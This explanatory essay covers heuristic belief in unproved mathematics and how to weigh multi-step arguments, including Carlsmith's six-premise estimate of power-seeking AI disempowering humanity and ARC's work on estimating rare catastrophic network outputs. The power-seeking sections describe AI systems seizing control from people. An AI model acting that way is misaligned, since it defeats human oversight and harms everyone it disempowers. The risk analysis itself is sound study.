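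Mathematicians had long had reasons to doubt the conjecture. If the signs of μ(n) behaved like coin tosses, M(x) would pass √x infinitely often. But coin tosses would also have broken the bound often in the range people had checked, where M(x) never did. Albert Ingham gave a better reason in 1942, when he showed that the conjecture would require exact numerical relations among the frequencies of the waves. Nobody knew why such relations would exist. If the frequencies were unrelated, the waves should eventually line up, though perhaps only at enormous x. Billions of successful checks were weak evidence against this, because the waves depend on ln x, which is only about 23 when x is ten billion.

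### Gowers on belief without proof

The mathematician Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asked where mathematicians' confidence in such statements comes from and whether it is rational. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that these checks should add little confidence, because almost all integers are far too large to check. Gowers replied that this matters only if small numbers are likely to be unrepresentative, and that here they differ from large numbers in a way that makes the checks more convincing. On average, larger even numbers can be written as a sum of two primes in more ways, so a counterexample would be most likely among the small numbers already checked.

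He found stronger support in a corrected version of the random model, which predicts roughly how many ways an even number n can be written as a sum of two primes. If n is a multiple of 3, subtracting a prime other than 3 from it never leaves a multiple of 3, so the remainder is more likely to be prime. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many such sums as other even numbers of similar size. The effect shows even in small cases, such as 96, which is a sum of two primes in seven ways, and 98, which is one in three ways. The published tables agree closely with the predicted numbers. This agreement supports Goldbach's conjecture more than a list of even numbers that satisfy it would, because the model makes many precise predictions and each could easily have failed, which makes the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule large.

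Not every argument Gowers considered rests on a model. Mathematicians widely believe that every digit sequence occurs in π with the frequency one would expect of random digits. Gowers argued that any bias would need a reason, and that almost all the reasons he could imagine would show up within the first million digits. He admitted that the second step was less secure. The number e^(π√163), for example, is

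262537412640768743.99999999999925…

and anybody who stopped after twelve decimal places would take it for a whole number. Advanced number theory explains why it comes so close. But that is a pattern that lasts a long time and then stops, whereas a bias in π would have to start after trillions of digits without one, which Gowers found much harder to imagine.

He saw in these cases a "no-miracle" principle, which holds that surprising facts in mathematics are always true for a reason. It applies only to natural statements, since one can always construct an artificial formula that fits the data so far and then stops fitting. On this view, somebody who calls an unproved statement "probably true" is judging how likely it is that a reason for it exists. That seems a fair description of what mathematicians do, but their judgement can go wrong because it depends on which reasons they can imagine.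 Mertens's conjecture was a natural statement that held in every case checked, but it was false for a reason that someone looking only at the tables would have had little chance of guessing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the same zeros that Odlyzko and te Riele used. It states that all of them, apart from a known "trivial" set, have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the primes stray from their expected density only about as much as a random set would.

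When Gowers wrote, his impression was that most mathematicians thought the hypothesis probably true but did not rule out its being false. They had several kinds of evidence:

- Computers had found no counterexample with an imaginary part up to about 3 × 10¹². Odlyzko had also examined 175 million consecutive zeros near 10²⁰, in regions where a failure was more likely.
- Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of the zeros have real part 1/2. A natural set of points would more plausibly lie entirely on that line, or scatter around it, than lie mostly on it with exceptions.
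- They had proved analogous statements for other zeta functions.
- Several non-obvious consequences of the hypothesis had turned out to be provable without it, and none had turned out to be false.

There was also evidence against relying on the calculations. Odlyzko, who had seen Mertens's conjecture fail after billions of successes, was agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that the zeta function "reaches its asymptotic behavior slowly", so even the zeros near 10²⁰ did not represent what happens much higher up. Mertens's conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, so by one of Pólya's patterns its disproof in 1985 counted slightly against the hypothesis.

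In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude raised a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2% in a closely related question about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted the company as saying it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

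The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. That last check addresses the gap between a specification and what people meant by it, which was easy to close here because the statement is short and specialists had already vetted it.

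Mathematicians are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, began a guide in the style of classical number theory, but the 22 November version still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others that it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the statement was true before most of them could say why, although they had been judging whether a reason was likely to exist.

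The heuristic arguments supported the correct conclusion, but one success is weak evidence about how confident people should have been. A probability of 99% is only about 1.4 times a probability of 70%, so the outcome barely favours someone who gave the hypothesis 99% over someone who gave it 70%.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A few days later a different expectation failed, this one about matrix multiplication. A matrix is a square array of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, and each block into four again, so the saving repeats at every level. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by 7 rather than 8, and since 2^2.81 is about 7, the total grows as n^2.81. The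 exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

In 2005 Cohn, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Group-theoretic Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication*, called it "widely believed" that ω is exactly 2. The grounds for this were much thinner than those for the Riemann hypothesis:

- The best known exponent had kept falling, from 2.81 in 1969 to below 2.38 in 1990 and about 2.371 by 2024.
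- Nobody could prove that more than a constant multiple of n² multiplications is necessary.
- Cohn and colleagues had two natural-looking conjectures, either of which would imply that ω is 2.
- The value 2 is appealing. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," said Chris Umans, one of their number, in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), where he also admitted that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart here.

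None of these distinguishes ω = 2 from a value such as ω = 2.25. In either case, we would expect to see exponents fall from 2.81 to 2.37, and we would expect to lack a good lower bound, because such bounds are extremely hard to prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be all that much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

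There were some signs that ω is greater than 2. According to Quanta Magazine, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who has held the record for the lowest exponent, once asked Strassen whether an exponent of 2 was achievable, and he answered with a string of noes. The blog post *limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) described a theorem that a broad family of methods, including those behind the records, could never be used to prove that ω is 2. The theorem is some evidence against 2, because every method would fail if ω were larger, but specialists could reasonably answer that somebody would find a different method.

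In early October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then proved the same bound by a more elementary route and gave an explicit algorithm, though one far too slow for any matrix that people will ever multiply. On 24 November OpenAI proved by contradiction that ω is also at least 9/4. If some method beat 9/4, it could be used to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than another theorem allows. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the number comes from a geometric picture in which the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms. The lower bound means that both of Cohn and colleagues' conjectures must be false, since each implied that ω is 2.

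Andreas Maier adds that the result would explain why decades of work stalled near 2.37. It can explain only a small part of the stall, because the new methods went on to reach 2.25.

Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2. He had been sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a larger value either. We can learn more about calibration from his colleagues' mistake than from the success of the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody who was 99% sure of 2 gave all other values a combined probability of 1%, while somebody who was undecided gave them 50%, so the outcome favours the undecided person by a factor of 50.

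People could have noticed beforehand that the two expectations differed in how easily they could be tested. Calculation could have refuted many predictions of the random model and the Riemann hypothesis, but hardly any that follow from the belief that ω is 2, because no computation on matrices of a practical size reveals the exponent. Gowers's principle suggests that a natural quantity has its value for a reason. This gives little help in such a case, because a reason for ω to be 9/4 would satisfy the principle just as well as a reason for it to be 2.

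### Making heuristic arguments formal

Mathematicians have long had rules for telling a valid proof from an invalid one, but they have no comparable rules for heuristic arguments. In a 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, tried to find some. They estimated that they could give a convincing probabilistic argument for more than 75% of the open problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not measure how easily they might have argued for something false.

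They called the program they were looking for a "heuristic estimator". It would weigh arguments about a mathematical quantity and return a best guess. Its default is the presumption of independence, and each argument supplies a connection that the default ignores.

A small circuit shows the procedure. Suppose that x, y and z are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. One gate outputs 1 if x and y are both 1, another outputs 1 if x and z are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the two gates does. Each gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. If they were independent, exactly one of them would do so with probability

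2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

Now someone points out that both gates depend on x. When x is 0, both output 0 and so does the circuit. When x is 1, the gates copy y and z, which differ half the time. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exactly right. In a circuit with millions of gates, nobody can follow every connection, so the arguments have to identify the ones that matter. Christiano and colleagues tried an estimator that tracks whichever correlations are given in the arguments, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

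Even an ideal estimator would not improve with every valid argument. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the guess further from it. This will sometimes happen by chance, but Christiano and colleagues add that a person who searches for misleading arguments can usually find some. This is a reason to ask how someone found the arguments they present, as well as whether each is sound.

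A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimate is 10 but it predicts that considering one more argument will change the estimate to 12, the estimate should already be 12.

Heuristic estimators are intended for neural networks. A trained network is in effect a very large circuit, and Christiano and colleagues expect formal proofs about such systems to be impossible. Random testing fails when the event is very rare, as the rule of three shows. An estimator might do better because it works from the structure of the circuit. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random trials, but for many circuits a person can do it with a short heuristic argument. If the same were possible for a network, its developers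 could estimate the chance of a catastrophic output too rare for any feasible test to produce.

Work since 2025 has made the goals more precise. That year the Alignment Research Center published a conjecture that shares the idea behind Gowers's no-miracle principle and concerns circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a typical circuit should send about one in 2ⁿ of them, or about 2ⁿ in total, to an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit with no such input would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. According to the conjecture, a fast program could recognise a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such input, but would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. Later in 2025 the centre also set a target for neural networks: to estimate a network's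 average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. If a method met this target on ordinary behaviour, people could check its record before trusting it on rare behaviour.

### How claims about AI differ

Some claims about AI are similar enough to these cases for the same methods to work. Whether a given network produces a certain output on one input in ten is a mathematical question that anyone can check by running the network. Estimators could build up a track record on such questions, much as the random model did on twin primes. An estimator that is reliable for common behaviour could still fail for rare behaviour because, as with Mertens's conjecture, something outside the tested range may behave differently for a reason nobody has thought of.

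The claims about AI that most divide people, such as whether a particular design would lead to AGI or whether AGI would end the human race, are less like these mathematical cases. In the twin-prime argument, the presumption of independence is the only step that is not valid deduction, so when the estimate was wrong, people knew where to look. An argument about AGI usually has many uncertain steps, and if its conclusion turned out to be false, we would not know which step was wrong. Number theorists have also compared hundreds of heuristic estimates with the facts, and from the failures they have learned to check small primes and to distrust Cramér's model over short intervals. Nobody has a comparable record of past AGI designs or disasters to learn from.

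So the belief that ω was 2 is probably a better guide to many arguments about AI than Goldbach's conjecture is. Experts supported it, progress had long been in the right direction, and 2 was an attractive end point, but it could still have been false. A person assessing a claim about AGI can ask what else the underlying theory predicts, and whether any of those predictions could already have turned out wrong. For instance, steady improvement in a system's performance supports the claim that its design leads to AGI only to the extent that a design that stops short of AGI would not have improved in the same way.

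## Weighing an argument with many uncertain steps

A person can find every step of an argument about AGI likely without finding its conclusion likely. Suppose an argument needs ten independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The premises of a real argument usually affect one another, so the general rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

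P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given". The last factor is the probability of C given that A and B are true, which may be very different from the probability of C today. A ship's passengers are unlikely to need the lifeboats, but quite likely to need them given that the ship has hit a rock and its pumps have failed.

The rule also applies to arguments that a system is safe. Developers sometimes present such an argument as a safety case, in which many smaller claims support a top-level claim. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), confidence in the top-level claim depends on confidence in every sub-claim, inference and piece of evidence beneath it. If a safety case needs twenty independent sub-claims and each is 99% certain, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false.

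### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to the fear that AI systems will permanently take control away from people. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They also make plans to pursue objectives, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Power helps with most objectives, so a system whose objectives were slightly wrong might have a reason to seek it.

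Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
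| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The total was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

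He had warned from the start that the figure was unstable. When he used low but defensible probabilities for all six premises, the product was about 1%, and with high ones it was about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, two people who differ moderately on each premise can reach very different final estimates.

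The product is also a lower bound on the risk, because it is the probability that all six premises are true, and a catastrophe could happen even if some were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith thought such cases would add a percentage point or two. If they made up a large part of the risk, the six premises would be a poor way to estimate it.

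### Splitting a claim into stages

Critics of this method argue that it gives low answers almost regardless of the subject. Their standard example is a forecast that Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave each a 50% chance. The product is 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By March 2016 Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%.

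Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, attributed errors of this kind to three habits. People fail to condition on the earlier stages, so they judge the later ones as things look today instead of supposing that Trump has already won a string of contests and is evidently a stronger candidate than anyone thought. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the product of their probabilities as low as they like. The last habit is hard to correct because extreme probabilities sound overconfident. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have had to assign probabilities of about 80% and 90% to the two remaining stages.

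A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* observed that trivial conditions could be added to any forecast, such as the vacuum of space not decaying in the meantime. If people are too modest to give any of these conditions more than 99%, ten of them lower the forecast probability by about a tenth.

Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. The example Yudkowsky considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that they can be revived later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy, which is reasonable, since one surprising election cannot show that a method usually fails. But another commenter found a real problem with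 Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make revival technology more likely to be developed. Someone working through some thirty conditions is unlikely to make every such adjustment.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He observed that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps about even odds and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

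Judging by their numbers, the method seems to explain only part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in six. Soares got 77% with three premises. With six, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, which is some evidence for his criticism. But on the same six premises, his estimate was still more than 13 times as high as Carlsmith's. Premises 3 and 5, on the difficulty of building safe systems and on whether the damage would grow into full disempowerment, together account for a factor of about 5. Soares thought, for example, that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, and that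 society would waste any warning it got.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. One could as easily say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Somebody who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival is only 22.5%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland similarly argued that people should ask both how humanity could avoid a catastrophe and how it could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

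Carlsmith answered that survival does not strictly require all three of Soares's conditions, since a field that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. He also held that some claims are conjunctive, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This seems right, so we can't tell from the number of steps whether a breakdown is misleading. We have to ask whether the conclusion needs each step, and whether the later probabilities take the earlier steps into account.

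### Two opposite mistakes with the same figures

The second of those questions can change the answer a lot. Suppose somebody assigns Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40% to premises 3, 4 and 5 without assuming that the earlier premises are true. Suppose also that all three depend on how carefully people handle AI, and that a careless world and a careful world are equally likely.

| Premise | In a careless world | In a careful world | Average |
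|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 4. Deployed systems do great damage | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| 5. The damage grows into disempowerment | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| All three | 50% | 0.2% | 25% |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 10%, but the correct figure is 25%, because the bad outcomes occur together in the careless world. If premise 3 is true, the world is probably the careless one, so the conditional probabilities of premises 4 and 5 are about 88% and 72% rather than 65% and 40%. With the other three premises unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is 12% rather than 5%.

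The multiple-stage objection succeeds in this situation. Carlsmith stated his probabilities as conditional ones, so the objection does not refute his estimate, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he adjusted those probabilities enough. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer connection between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. Raising that premise's probability to 80% would bring the total to about 10%. He also suggested making any common cause a separate premise, as the table does with carelessness.

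People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. The claim that AI systems will crash the banks, seize the power grid and disempower humanity cannot be more probable than the claim that they will disempower humanity, because every future that fits the longer claim also fits the shorter one. A reader may still find the longer claim easier to believe because it explains how the disempowerment happens.

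Someone could make this mistake with Carlsmith's argument by reading the six premises as a story. Each event makes the next one easier to imagine, so the reader might conclude that the whole story is about as likely as a typical step, perhaps 60%. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises can't consistently believe this, because they give only a 21% chance that all three are true, and the later premises can only lower it. Carlsmith himself had doubts about the scenario because it seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He added that a shorter argument doesn't avoid this problem, because it may depend on conditions that it leaves unstated.

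People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate it when they judge the parts separately and then multiply. Knowing about one mistake can lead people into the other. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy may find a misleading list of stages more persuasive. One partial check is to group the steps differently and see whether the result changes, as it did by eight points for Soares.

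### Bundles of weak arguments

A chain of reasoning fails if any one of its premises is false. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion can be much more reliable, because if one fails, the others may still hold.

Suppose a buyer starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4, that a new type of battery will last ten years. Five pieces of weak evidence count in the battery's favour: an engineer recommends it, a magazine praises it, a large company has ordered it, a competitor has copied it, and the shop offers a long guarantee. If each would certainly be present for a good battery and present half the time for a bad one, each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are also independent, their combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32. By Bayes's rule, the odds become 32:4, a probability of 89%.

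Now suppose that the engineer, the magazine and the others may all have relied on the same laboratory test, and that there is a 10% chance that this test would pass a bad battery. If it did, all five would speak in the battery's favour. The probability of finding all five for a bad battery is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.128

rather than 1/32, which is 0.031. The combined ratio falls from 32 to about 7.8, and the buyer's probability from 89% to 66%. Finding more arguments of the same kind hardly helps. Ten independent ones would have taken the buyer to 99.6%, but ten that share the test reach only 71%, and no number of them could do noticeably better, because the test alone accounts for a tenth of bad batteries.

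Shared errors of this kind are easy to miss when the arguments look different. Carlsmith pointed to one in his own case. He discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, and most of them were in that group partly because they were already concerned about it. Agreement from ten of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement from ten randomly chosen people who had studied the question.

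Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expanded the contrast between chains and bundles into a broader account of decision-making in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He noted that his account overlapped with the ideas of a former colleague, Jonah Sinick, who had compared using many weak arguments with using one relatively strong one. In sequence thinking, a person combines their best guesses on each question in a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of each according to its robustness, which is the extent to which its conclusion would survive more information and thought.

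Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. His sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty. The vaccination charity's estimate drops by 50% twice, leaving a quarter of the original. The space charity's drops by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The sequence thinker still prefers the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. The cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but gives it little weight because it is so speculative. The cluster thinker prefers the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable calculation, a better organisation, expert support and a better track record.

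The main reason to prefer cluster thinking here is that a single error or omission can make the conclusion of a sequence badly wrong. Karnofsky's example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which listed ten propositions and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them actually had a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, his answer would be thousands of times too high. Karnofsky also observed that successful forecasting systems combine several models and do not let an uncertain one dominate.

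Karnofsky acknowledged that cluster thinking is hard to explain to other people and can give the claim that one charity is better run as much weight as the claim that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. If the second claim were true, a cluster thinker would miss it. He therefore recommended cluster thinking for choosing what to do, and sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, because sequence thinking makes assumptions explicit. The perspectives in a cluster can also share an error, like the battery buyer's. Expert opinion and conventional wisdom count as two perspectives, but if the public learned its view from the experts, a mistake by the experts makes both wrong.

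### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Even a calculation with no uncertain premises may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for reports that put the probability of a catastrophe extremely low. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is

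P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times what the report stated. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the first term smaller barely reduces the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses particle colliders, gives the example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even an estimate that low would leave a risk of one in 100,000 if the reader's other two figures stayed the same.

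Ord and colleagues used 0.1% for the chance of a flaw in their own example, which gives a risk of one in a million, but they thought this optimistic. One study had estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They divided possible flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation:

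- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Modelling:** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** Hospital staff make errors in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, though they have every reason to get them right.

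The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used an argument of around 30 steps to conclude that the chance of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated limit on the risk of disaster.

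The collider's safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused energetic collisions throughout the history of the Earth and the Moon without destroying either. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was not sufficient evidence that such collisions are safe. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a serious flaw, but their conclusion still seems to have been right.

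P(X | not A) is therefore important, and it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A flawed safety argument mostly leaves readers with whatever they would have believed without it, and is not evidence of danger. The 0.1% in the example is therefore really a judgement about how dangerous the activity seemed beforehand. If that figure were one in a million, the total would be about one in 90 million. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is harmless. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also applied the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that one should accept the report's estimate, the remaining 10% still raises a risk of one in a billion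 to about one in ten million.

Correcting for a possible flaw in an argument changes an estimate greatly only when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly misconceived, and would otherwise accept his 5% estimate of the risk. If the reader would put the risk at 1% without the argument, the combined estimate is 3.8%. If the reader would put it at 20%, the combined estimate is 9.5%. A possible flaw can therefore move a moderate estimate in either direction, but not by a factor of thousands.

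A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk from flaws. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second safety argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe is still 0.1% when both are flawed, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in ten million. But if half of each argument's 1% comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5%, and the total risk falls only to about one in 200,000.

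Ord and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole as a good example of separate arguments. Several physical theories implied that any such black hole would vanish almost at once. If those theories were wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced equally dangerous ones long ago. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

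## Arguing that an unbuilt AI design will work

The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider could point to cosmic rays, which had produced similar collisions for billions of years. People who argue that a new AI design will work usually have no such record. Ben Goertzel's argument for CogPrime is a useful example because he wrote it out at length and acknowledged what it lacked.

CogPrime is a design for a program with roughly human-like general intelligence. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) gives an overview of the design, and *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) describes the architecture at book length. In 2012 only part of it existed as software, in an open-source project called OpenCog. Goertzel thought that a finished system could plausibly reach the human level without a scientific breakthrough. He thought a moderate-sized team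 could build it with some years of sustained work, and would then have to teach it much as people teach a child.

### Cognitive synergy

CogPrime divides memory into several kinds and gives each its own learning methods. A logic system called PLN reasons from uncertain facts. MOSES evolves small programs, which store knowledge of how to do things. An attention system assigns an artificial currency to items in memory, and the items with the most get processed first. Most of the methods read and write the same network of knowledge, the AtomSpace.

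Each method can become unworkably slow on its own. If PLN needs eight steps to reach a conclusion and has ten options at each step, there are 100 million possible chains of reasoning, and every further step multiplies that number by ten. Goertzel's central hypothesis, cognitive synergy, is that the methods can help one another avoid this growth. The attention system can indicate which facts are relevant to PLN's reasoning. A pattern miner can find earlier chains of reasoning that resemble the present one. Where neither gives enough guidance, MOSES can look for features that the relevant items share. If this help reduces the options to two at each step, only 256 chains remain.

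Whether this works depends on how accurate the other methods are. If they keep the right option 95% of the time at each step, the right chain has about a 66% chance of surviving all eight steps. If they keep it 60% of the time, the chance is under 2%. The methods also need to get stuck on different problems. MOSES faces a combinatorial explosion too, and relies partly on PLN to judge which earlier problems resemble the current one. When both are stuck on the same problem, neither can help the other, just as a majority vote among three programs doesn't protect against a fault that two of them share.

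Goertzel called these synergies "absolutely critical" and thought their absence was the main reason AI had not reached the human level. But he described his reasons for expecting them as "essentially qualitative". He had proved no theorems about them and had observed them only in simple cases. Simple cases are weak evidence because a combinatorial explosion does little harm when a problem is small.

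He later tried to make the idea precise. His *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, and presented the result as a hopeful step towards proving interesting theorems. According to a later summary in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the model defines what it means for a process to be stuck, and expresses synergy as an inequality between the amounts of effort that different routes to a result require. A definition like this could let somebody measure synergy in a working system, but it gives no new reason to expect that CogPrime would have any.

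### Fourteen claims and their support

Goertzel listed 14 claims and wrote that readers who accept them "should probably accept" that CogPrime is a viable approach to AGI. Some are very broad, such as the claim that a system can achieve general intelligence by using perception and memory to predict which actions will serve its goals. Another combines nine choices of technique. He said most of the 14 claims were "only heuristically argued for", and his support for them varied a good deal.

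| Claim | Main support | Limits of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of memory need their own methods | Analogy: the brain has special structures for skills and for motivation | The brain's hardware is very different from a computer's |
| An AGI can follow a path like a child's | Analogy: childhood is the best-understood route to adult intelligence | Goertzel wrote that psychology has no unified account of that route |
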